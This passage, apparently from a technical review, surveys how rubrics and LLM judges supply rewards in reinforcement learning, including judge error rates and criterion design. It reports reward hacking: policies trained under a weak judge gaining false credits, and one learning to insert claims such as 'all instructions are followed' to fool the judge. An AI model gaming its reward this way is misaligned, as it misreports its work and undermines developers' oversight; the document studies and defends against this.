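This comparison favours the measurements. The classifier was given the changes from a clean original, while Opus was given only the finished rubric and had "nothing is wrong" as an extra possible answer. A developer with a new rubric has no clean original either, so some of the classifier's best clues would be unavailable. For example, deleting half of the criteria removed 7.3 of them on average, a drop that can't be seen without the original.

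The content validity ratio is more useful for a new rubric because it can be interpreted on its own. When researchers made half of the criteria hackable, the average ratio fell by 0.70 on its scale from −1 to 1. Making criteria rigid or misaligned also lowered the average, and it fell further as more criteria were damaged. A low average therefore suggests that many criteria measure the wrong thing.

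The similarity score responded only to duplicates, and it didn't rise as their number grew because it averages over the similar pairs. The share of weight on background and irrelevant material, the measurement meant to detect irrelevant content most directly, did not respond reliably to any of the eight defects.

GPT-5.5 simulated all the experts in these tests. The ratio fell by similar amounts when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with two models from Anthropic and one from Google, so the result doesn't depend on one model. It is still unclear whether human experts would vote the same way.

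**Merging criteria.** Aich and colleagues measure a rubric's weighted relevance, which improved when the rubric got worse. To calculate it, they multiply each criterion's rating on each objective by that objective's importance, add up the results for each criterion, and average the sums over all criteria.

Suppose an answer has two equally important objectives, a safe dose and repeat blood tests, and the rubric has one criterion for each. Each criterion covers all of one objective and none of the other, so its relevance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the average across the two criteria is also 0.5. Merging them into "Recommends a safe dose and repeat blood tests" gives a single criterion that covers both objectives and has a relevance of 1.

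The average has doubled, but the rubric measures nothing new and has lost information. An answer with a safe dose but no blood tests used to get half of the points and now gets none, the same as an answer with a dangerous dose.

Merging criteria raised weighted relevance in the experiment as well, and more merging raised it further. Aich and colleagues warn that a rubric writer trained to maximise this average would learn to write compound criteria. They recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside the average.

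### Splitting criteria that most responses meet

Splitting broad criteria into narrower ones can also improve coverage. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) developed a method at Meta that does this automatically, described in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They reason that a criterion most responses meet can't do much to separate good responses from better ones.

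1. A model writes a first rubric from the prompt and eight sample responses.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower criteria on the same subject.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. Others remove criteria that contradict an existing one, or that repeat at least 70% of its meaning.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments.
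5. The final weights reduce the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree.

The case for removing overlap is statistical. Treat each criterion as a vote on which of two responses is better. Suppose there are $m$ criteria with equal weight. Each one favours the better response by an average margin $\mu$, its errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of picking the wrong response is then at most

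$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The second fraction gives the effective number of independent criteria. Twenty criteria count as 20 if they are uncorrelated, but as only 1.9 if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, seven criteria already count as 1.75, so thirteen more would add almost nothing.

The weights in step 5 come from the formula

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

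where $\Sigma$ records how the verdicts vary together and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose verdicts on two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, and a third criterion is independent of both. If all three verdicts vary equally, the formula gives weights of about 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The overlapping pair's share of the total falls from 67% to 59%. If the pair counted as one criterion, its share would be 50%, so the formula corrects only part of the double counting.

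Calculating these weights requires only the judge's verdicts, with no labels for which responses are better. But the formula reduces the weights of correlated criteria whether they repeat each other or measure different qualities that often occur together. For example, answers that recommend a safe bicarbonate dose probably also tend to explain why the correction should be partial. The formula would then reduce both weights, even though both criteria matter.

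Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o different rubrics and tested how often it picked the better of two responses. They used JudgeBench and PPE, a collection of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
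| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The full method gained 17.7 points on JudgeBench over using no rubric, but 11.2 of those points came from letting the writer see sample responses. On PPE, the samples alone didn't help, and the gain came from splitting and filtering. The study didn't test splitting without the filters, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

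The samples also have to be good. Half of them came from GPT-4o and half from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a small Llama model replaced Gemini, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%.

The rubrics were useful in training too. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 everyday prompts and tested it on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks. The model scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training on unsplit rubrics from the same kind of samples, and 82.8% after training with the full method. On HealthBench-Hard, the scores were 55.9%, 59.3% and 61.7%.

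They also report that the training reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier methods. That figure is hard to interpret because each method scored its policy with its own rubrics. A policy starts with a lower score on a stricter rubric, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage increase.

### Where splitting goes wrong

Some of the finished rubrics that Shen and colleagues print are worse than the first drafts. In one prompt, a user wants the shortest possible sales email. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria, and the word limit has become a vague criterion about concise language. The other criteria require, among other things, an analogy, a case study, dollar amounts, a free audit and an outline of the service. A short email would fail most of them.

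The duplicate filter also missed obvious repeats. In the same rubric, two criteria reward the claim that a faster website improves search rankings. The final rubric for an essay about monkeys has 33 criteria, and two of them cover, in almost the same words, how monkeys support biodiversity through their interactions with other species.

Splitting nearly reversed a sensible criterion for a question about the Greek influence on science. The first rubric rewarded responses that avoided crediting the Greeks with modern practices such as peer review. The final rubric rewarded responses that described how Greek methods of argument shaped peer review.

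These rubrics cover more topics than the first drafts, but many of the topics are irrelevant to the user's request. The splitting rule partly causes this because it treats any criterion that most responses meet as too broad, but a requirement can be easy to meet and still be necessary. If seven of eight sample responses recommended only a partial correction of the patient's acidosis, the rule would trigger a search for narrower criteria, even though the eighth response could be the dangerous one.

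Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can go too far and pick up quirks of the sample responses. They rely on the duplicate filter and the stopping rule to prevent this. They also advise switching off the filter that favours the stronger model's responses when people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) found in *CriterAlign* that the method lowered a judge's agreement with people on programming tasks. They tested it on 3,785 pairs of answers that people had compared, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The judge agreed with people 60.4% of the time without a rubric, 55.0% with split rubrics and weights chosen by a model, and 51.6% with split rubrics and weights adjusted for correlation. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, the adjusted weights had worked better than the model's.

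The criteria were still somewhat useful. Agreement rose to 61.8% when Li and colleagues had the judge compare both answers directly on each criterion instead of grading each answer separately. Two programs can both meet a criterion even though one meets it much better, and separate yes-or-no verdicts don't record that difference.

Comparing responses directly takes a lot of compute in training, since a group of 16 responses contains 120 possible pairs. Comparing each response with a single baseline, as Rubric-ARM does, would require far fewer comparisons.

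### Whether to remove duplicates

If a rubric has more criteria than it needs, deleting some should do little harm. Liu and colleagues tested this while developing CDRRM, their method for writing short rubrics from evidence in the responses. Most rubrics in the data they examined had at least seven criteria. They deleted one to three criteria at random from each training example and retrained a model that picks the better of two responses. Its accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%, compared with 95.65% for the full rubrics.

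That is good evidence that some criteria are redundant for choosing between two responses, where one clear difference can be enough. It is weaker evidence that they are redundant for training a policy, which has to learn from every quality the rubric measures. Random deletion can also hide the effect of losing a vital criterion, because that criterion survives in most examples.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, looked at what extra criteria contain. They trained an AI agent to answer questions by searching for information, while a second model wrote new criteria for each of the agent's actions and scored the action. They varied the number of criteria per action from one to nine and sorted the results into three types:

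- **Exact duplicates** repeat a criterion word for word. These were rare.
- **Semantic duplicates** express the same theme in different words. These made up most of the repetition.
- **Diverse rubrics** cover separate themes. They became less common as the number of criteria grew.

Rubrics with nine criteria still covered only about three themes. The agent did best with three criteria, answering 42.8% of the test questions correctly. It did worse with five or seven and partly recovered with nine.

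Tian and colleagues interpret the semantic duplicates as the model emphasising what matters most, rather than just noise. Criteria on the same theme got fairly similar scores, so writing several of them gives that theme more weight. But the agent's results don't show that this emphasis helped, since the agent never did better than it did with three criteria.

Fu and colleagues, whose rubrics pool criteria from five roles, make a stronger case for keeping duplicates. They argue that a criterion produced by several roles is probably important, and that merging the duplicates would reduce its influence. They also note that a model used to identify duplicates can introduce its own biases. They therefore delete only exact repeats.

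To test this choice, they had a model merge the overlapping criteria and remove the conflicting ones. Every model they tested did worse with the merged rubrics on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench, for example, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 47.1% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 65.1% to 57.1% with Qwen2.5-32B.

The drop is large, but it doesn't show that repetition made the longer rubrics better. Merging can produce compound criteria, which are themselves a defect. The model may also have deleted criteria that were not duplicates, and shorter rubrics produce more ties. A better test would replace each group of duplicates with one clear criterion that carries their combined weight. If accuracy still fell, that would show that repetition itself helps. It could help because a judge that misreads one wording of a requirement may understand another.

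Repetition is also better evidence of importance when the criteria's writers are independent. If five doctors separately ask for repeat blood tests, their agreement is much like five "essential" votes, and the criterion deserves a high weight. Five roles played by one model are less independent, because the model may bring the same habits to each. GPT-4o wrote both of the arithmetic criteria in the bicarbonate rubric in a single list, so their overlap is no reason to think the arithmetic matters more.

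## Testing whether the judge can apply the criteria

A rubric can cover the right things in the right proportions and still give a wrong reward, because a judge model has to apply it. The step-by-step criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both the arithmetic and a lower, adjusted dose. Answer A shows the arithmetic but recommends the full 780 mEq, so it fails. Suppose the judge sees the correct arithmetic, overlooks the second half of the criterion and marks it as met. A gains 0.7 points:

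$$r_A = \frac{2.0+0.7}{5.3} \approx 0.51 \qquad r_B = \frac{2.6}{5.3} \approx 0.49$$

The dangerous answer now scores higher than the safe one, so GRPO would favour it over B. Reading the rubric wouldn't reveal this problem, because the criterion clearly requires both things.

### Counting two kinds of error

A developer can look for such errors before training:

1. The untrained policy answers a sample of the training prompts.
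2. The training judge, which will later supply the reward, gives a verdict on every criterion.
3. A reference panel grades the same responses. The panel consists of stronger judges, preferably from different companies, and never supplies any reward.
4. The developer counts the false credits, where the training judge marks an unmet criterion as met, and the false refusals, where it marks a met criterion as failed.

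The two counts should stay separate because overall agreement can be misleading. If the responses meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that marks everything as met will agree with the panel 80% of the time, even though its verdicts are useless for training.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge error, shows how the two kinds of error weaken the training signal. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits, and $\rho^-$ the share of met criteria that it refuses. If the errors are otherwise random, the signal shrinks to the fraction

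$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When verdicts are yes or no, $J$ is the reward gain that Fan and colleagues calculate for each criterion. If $J$ is zero, the verdicts carry no information about whether a response meets the criterion, and if it is negative, training favours responses that fail the criterion.

### Why false credits do more harm

The formula treats false credits and false refusals alike, and an experiment with random errors roughly supports that. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks while deliberately corrupting the pass-or-fail verdicts. With 50% false credits and 5% false refusals, the model's best average score on the unit tests was 0.878, and with the rates swapped it was 0.896. When the rates were 50% and 15%, the score was instead higher with more false credits (0.886) than with more false refusals (0.860). Each setting had only one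 or two runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

A judge model's errors, however, vary systematically with what the response contains, which the policy controls. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training with faulty rewards, notes that AI-generated verdicts can add systematic biases. If the judge credits the step-by-step criterion whenever a response contains correct arithmetic, the policy can earn those points on every dosing question without ever recommending a lower dose. GRPO makes such responses more likely, so the error becomes more common as training goes on.

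When the judge wrongly refuses credit, it lowers the policy's score, so training moves the policy away from the responses that trigger the error. This can still do harm, for instance if the judge rejects a clear warning and the policy learns to write a clumsier one. But this kind of error tends to become rarer during training, whereas wrongly giving credit tends to become more common.

### A weak judge and a strong one

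Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far false credits spread. Their study, which Scale AI published in May 2026, uses a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first had several candidate judges grade responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared the verdicts with the panel's majority vote:

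| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False credits, medicine | False refusals, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

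These error rates are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often a judge credits an unmet criterion. Suppose the panel found 30 of every 100 criteria met. Qwen3-30B-A3B would then have credited 37.1 of the 70 unmet criteria, or 53%, and marked 1 of the 30 met criteria as unmet. Its $J$ would be about 0.44, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, as their strong one. RaR also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. Judges like it remain common partly because they cost much less to run. The researchers used each judge to train one policy on about 12,500 medical prompts and another on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, the two training runs differed only in the judge.

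They also compared the panel with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the medical verdicts, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2, and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored 76.3. The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge, so when the two disagree, the panel may be wrong. The evidence that the weak judge is worse is firmer, because comparisons with both the panel and the experts support it.

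### How much of the new credit is false

To follow the errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts. They find the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check. A new credit counts as incorrect if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the incorrect share of the new credits, counted by rubric weight:

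$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

For example, suppose the judge newly credits a bicarbonate answer with the dosing criterion, worth 1.0, and the step-by-step criterion, worth 0.7. If the whole panel rejects only the step-by-step credit, the rate for that answer is 0.7/1.7, or 41%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise under the weak judge in medicine, so the rise wasn't limited to a small policy.

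These exploitation rates are far higher than GPT-4o-mini's rate of false credits on medical responses before training, which was 10.3%. The 10.3% is a share of all verdicts, including correct refusals to give credit, while the exploitation rate is a share of only the credits that the policy has just gained. A judge with an acceptable error rate before training can therefore still have a serious problem later.

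The rate can also rise because genuine progress slows, so that errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the total amount of false credit also grew.

On HealthBench, a separate check graded by GPT-4.1, the untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at step 450. Each run was done only once.

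### What the judge gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four main runs in which the training judge gave credit incorrectly. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence about why the training judge had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same, so wording that helps one judge should help the other.

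**Crediting part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** This error lifts answer A above answer B. Usually the response met one requirement and missed another. The grading instructions already told the judges to mark a criterion as met only if the response satisfied every part, so a reminder in the prompt is not enough, and splitting the criterion is safer.

The same instructions made an exception for lists that follow "such as", "for example" or "including", where a single item was enough to meet the criterion. Under that rule, a response that recommends only a repeat pH test would meet the criterion "Recommends repeat blood tests, including pH and potassium". An author who needs both tests should leave out "including" and give each its own criterion.

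**Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** In about half of these cases, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made. In the rest, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. For example, a response might recommend "150 mEq to start with" without explaining why the first dose is less than the full 780 mEq. The judge may fill in the reason itself and mark the justification criterion as met. The criterion's author can require the explanation explicitly: "States why the first dose is smaller than 780 mEq. Recommending a smaller dose is not enough."

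**Matching too loosely (29.4%).** In most of these cases, the judge checked only whether the response was on the right topic. In the others, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A warning that severe acidosis can stop the heart is on topic for the bicarbonate question, but it isn't a warning about correcting too fast. The criterion can exclude the related idea explicitly: "Warns that correcting too fast can make the blood too alkaline. A warning about acidosis itself does not count." A response could still meet this criterion in different words, such as "alkalosis" or "the pH may overshoot".

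The developer should test these rewrites against human verdicts as well as those of other models, because a clearer criterion can lead every judge to the same wrong reading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that clarifies criteria without human labels. The new wording made judges agree more with one another, but it did not make them agree more with people.

### Credit for something that isn't there

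*MetaRubric*, published in October 2026, examines a more extreme error it calls vacuous credit, in which the judge gives credit for a criterion although the response contains none of the required content. In its example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. General safety advice and empty assurances can also earn points this way.

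To measure this, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. In one copy, it removed everything that the criterion required but kept the general statements, and in the other it did the reverse. This is a large-scale version of the flip test that Mehta and colleagues use when they write criteria.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general statements |
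|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

An ideal judge would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Deleting the required content made GPT-4o-mini withdraw only 18% of its credits, and deleting irrelevant sentences made it withdraw 7%. Its verdicts therefore depended only slightly on the content it was supposed to check. This result depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted all the required content, since any that remained would justify some of the credit.

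The remedy in *MetaRubric* is to have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion. Satisfaction is how well the response fulfils the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required information or action, and support is whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

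The stent response would score zero on coverage because it doesn't include the question, so it would earn no credit even if the judge rated its satisfaction highly. A response with the wrong number might score well on coverage but fail on satisfaction.

The same judge gives all three scores, so it could make the same mistake in each. For most tasks, the researchers therefore add a check that doesn't use the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the policy's response and answers multiple-choice questions about the facts it should contain. If the response lacks those facts, the small model has nothing to base its answers on.

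A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 13.02 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard with the full method, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the coverage and support checks, together with a related limit on unsupported claims, lowered the full method's score by 1.22 points. Each setting had one training run.

Some criteria are worded too loosely for scoring to fix. A remark about regional differences would arguably meet "considers the patient's location", so *MetaRubric* recommends "asks for the patient's location" instead.

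### One criterion at a time or all together

A judge can grade all of a rubric's criteria in one call or grade each criterion in a separate call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on instruction-following tasks. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

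| How the judge graded | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria together, with reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, with reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

The signal $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. When GPT-4.1 gives reasons, $J$ is 0.64 if it grades each criterion separately and 0.41 if it grades them together. The choice of judge also matters less when the judge grades each criterion separately and gives reasons. Three judges' overall scores for the same responses ranged from 62% to 74% with this method, compared with 55% to 80% with the quickest one.

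Pan and colleagues' test probably exaggerates the benefit of grading each criterion in a separate call, because they kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed when grading whole lists, and then derived the correct answers mainly from models that graded the criteria separately. Mahmoud and colleagues found a much smaller difference on medical responses, where separate calls changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

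*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading tool, grades each criterion in a separate call by default so that the judge's opinion on one doesn't affect the next. Rao and Callison-Burch adopted this default from earlier research and did not test it themselves. In training, with 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, RaR's medical data would need 120 calls per prompt instead of 16. A developer could grade the test sample both ways and use separate calls only if they reduce false credits. Asking the judge for reasons before its verdict may improve grading with fewer calls, though it makes the judge's output longer.

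### Choosing a judge for the task

The choice of judge model can matter more than the settings. Rao and Callison-Burch tried three judges on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash's verdict was identical to the reference 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano's 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's 19.4%. Removing either the example answers or the random ordering of options changed these figures by less than five points, and sometimes raised them. A majority vote of the three models matched the reference 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone, so a panel should not include weak judges just for variety.

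In a separate test on all 100 conversations, Gemini was lenient overall. It recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. With such a judge, a criterion against padding would do little, however well worded. A language model produced the conversations and reference verdicts, so these figures are a reason to test for the problem but don't estimate how common it is.

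Recent judges do better on clear criteria. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and on records of AI coding agents at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of the coding records, with 89.4%. Measured against the final agreed verdicts, the human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records. Peng and colleagues had removed subjective, compound and unverifiable criteria, so a judge would probably do worse on an unedited rubric.

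Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on the reports but 71.6% on the coding records, which are about seven times as long. In one coding example, a hidden instruction told an assistant never to reveal secret keys or mention the rule itself. The assistant refused to give out a key but told the user about the rule. The judge credited it with keeping the instruction hidden because it had withheld the key.

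Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the judge helps only if its errors vary between runs. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same criteria, and its verdicts agreed 97.2% of the time. A judge that consistent will repeat most of its mistakes, so a majority vote can't remove them. Peng and colleagues likewise found that extra votes brought diminishing returns.

The developer should also repeat the check during training, because the policy's responses change. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 100 responses from ten points in a training run, with 664 criteria in total. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of the verdicts. People can check a sample of that size by hand, and drawing it from the whole run can reveal judging errors that the policy has learned to trigger.

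### Training the judge

If no affordable judge is accurate enough, a developer can train one on expert verdicts. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, did this at Meta with Llama 4 Maverick. Experts decided whether each response met each criterion in its rubric and explained why. Judges often get compound criteria wrong, such as one that required trail names in headers that were bold, italic and underlined. In that example, the expert marked the criterion as failed because the headers were only bold.

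The model first learned to imitate these explanations and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with the share of its verdicts that matched the experts' as the reward. He and colleagues measured its agreement with experts on held-back examples by the F1 score, which is 1 when the judge credits exactly the right criteria:

| Judge | F1 score |
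|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After imitating experts | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

Training brought the judge level with o3-mini, but a score of 0.728 still leaves many errors. A much smaller model trained for a narrow task can also do well. On college chemistry exam answers, Rao and Callison-Burch got 80.7% of verdicts right with Gemini 3 Flash and five graded examples. Other researchers had reached 86.8% with an older, far smaller model that they trained on the same kind of answers.

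He and colleagues also found that their policy did better on the AdvancedIF benchmark when it earned a reward only for meeting every criterion (58.1%) than when it earned partial credit (53.6%). They suggest that partial credit lets more of the judge's mistakes into the reward. But the benchmark also counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

In early experiments by He and colleagues, the policy learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it credit. The trained judge was harder to fool, though they support this with examples, not counts. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required the last sentence to be complete. When they left these criteria out, the self-praise and overlong responses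 tended to come back.

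## What goes wrong when criteria are too narrow

Flawed criteria can make the reward wrong even when the judge applies them correctly. Good answers fail an over-specific criterion because it requires one particular content or wording. If a rubric is incomplete, a bad answer can score well because important qualities aren't measured. People often complain that rubrics are "too narrow" without distinguishing between these two faults.

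The bicarbonate rubric has both faults. Its dosing criterion requires "about 150 mEq", so the safe answer B loses 1.0 point out of 5.3, or 0.19. The other fault would show in an answer D that met all seven criteria and scored 1.0, but also added two pages on unrelated causes of acidosis and told the doctor that bicarbonate will raise the patient's potassium. Bicarbonate lowers potassium, and a low level can disturb the heart's rhythm. D would lose no points for either addition, because no criterion covers them. Accepting B's dose and penalising D's mistake are separate fixes, and neither would change the other answer's score.

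Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, proposes a test for the criteria used in university marking. The test is to look for, or invent, an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and then a piece that does well on every criterion but isn't good. The criteria are sufficient only if neither can be found or invented. A rule of thumb from the educator Grant Wiggins, which appears in *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024), covers only the second case: if a student can score highly on all the criteria and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong.

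### The case for specific criteria

The obvious way to avoid over-specific criteria is to use general ones, and Gunjal and colleagues tried this. They gave the judge the same four criteria for every prompt. The response should contain no factual errors, answer all essential parts of the question in enough detail, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. An early version of their paper gives these results:

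| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| General list, weighted sum | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Prompt-specific rubrics by o3-mini, weighted sum | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt-specific rubrics by GPT-4o, weighted sum | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Prompt-specific rubrics by o3-mini, one overall rating | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Prompt-specific rubrics by GPT-4o, one overall rating | 31.9% | 36.6% |

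On HealthBench, the general list did no better than using no rubric. The best prompt-specific version beat it by 7 points, but also combined the criteria differently. The prompt-specific versions that used weighted sums led the general list by 1 to 5 points on HealthBench and trailed it on the science questions. The science scores had standard deviations of up to 5 points over four repeats of the test, so the general list's lead there may mean little.

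A second experiment, on HealthBench's own prompts, favours specific criteria more clearly. The general list scored 29.0%, and the full prompt-specific rubrics scored 37.2%. Specificity doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the writer of the specific rubrics had seen reference answers and the general list contained no medical information.

That information is probably much of the reason for using specific criteria. To apply "contains no factual errors" to the bicarbonate question, a judge has to identify 780 mEq as dangerous. A judge that does might fail answer A on correctness and practical needs, for a score of 0.5, and give B full marks. A judge that only checks the arithmetic might give A full marks and give B 0.75 because it shows no working. Four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria also allow only five scores, so many of the 16 responses in a group will tie.

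If specific criteria work by supplying knowledge, they should help weak judges most. In another of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, did benefit most from a rubric. Policies trained on its ratings scored 26.7% with one and 22.0% without. Rubrics raised scores by 0.1 points with Qwen-14B, 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as judges get larger.

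### The objection from education

Teachers argued about specific criteria long before anyone used them to train a model. The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997) by James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing. He describes a test that shows students a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asks which materials people had to invent before vacuum bottles could be widely used. Every criterion in the rubric is about that one picture. Popham grants that such criteria make scoring faster and help scorers agree, but he calls them "essentially worthless" for teaching because teachers and students can't learn anything from them about the skill the task tests.

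Popham criticizes overly general criteria just as strongly. He complains that many published rubrics amount to saying that a really good response is really good. He wants three to five criteria, each describing a teachable part of the skill that applies to many similar tasks.

People in education disagree about how general a rubric should be. In a blog post, the assessment writer Linda Suskie (2023) reports that the rubric experts she reviewed all preferred general rubrics, while Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) describe the question as debated.

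Part of Popham's objection doesn't apply to training a model. He wanted criteria that teachers could plan lessons around and students could use to check their own work, but a policy normally doesn't see the rubric. Suskie (2016) points out that task-specific rubrics can give away the correct response, so teachers can't share them with students. Hiding the rubric from the policy avoids that problem.

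When Mahmoud and colleagues put each medical prompt's rubric into the untrained model's instructions, its responses earned 75% of the available reward from the reference panel, compared with 25% without the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The model can therefore do most of what these rubrics require, but the requirements are hard to guess from the prompt.

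Popham also had in mind a class that prepares for a single test. If students practise one multistep solution, they may do poorly on a different test of the same skill. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical policies on about 12,500 prompts, five times each. Memorising the answer to one prompt is little use on the others, and the policies also improved on prompts they hadn't trained on, so they must have learned something more general than individual answers.

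A policy trained on thousands of rubrics could still fall short of medical skill, because it learns whatever earns points across many of them. If most medical rubrics give credit for advice to see a doctor, the policy can add that advice to every response, whether or not the patient needs it. Popham's warning against confusing the test with the skill therefore still applies, but to the collection of rubrics rather than to each one.

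Popham tells teachers who must choose between consistent scoring and teaching value to choose teaching value. Losing consistency matters more in training than in a classroom, because a policy learns from the scores themselves and learns little from inconsistent ones.

### Sadler's objection

Sadler's argument carries over better because it doesn't depend on who sees the criteria. He argues that any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published lists for marking essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and thought there were more to find. Some essays will have strengths or weaknesses that the chosen criteria miss, and those essays will get the wrong mark.

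Sadler thinks longer lists don't solve this, because the more criteria an assessor divides quality into, the harder it is to combine them into an overall judgment. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and in any pair the combination may matter more than either criterion alone, but a weighted sum doesn't capture this. He also thinks some qualities can't be put into words, so they can't appear on any list.

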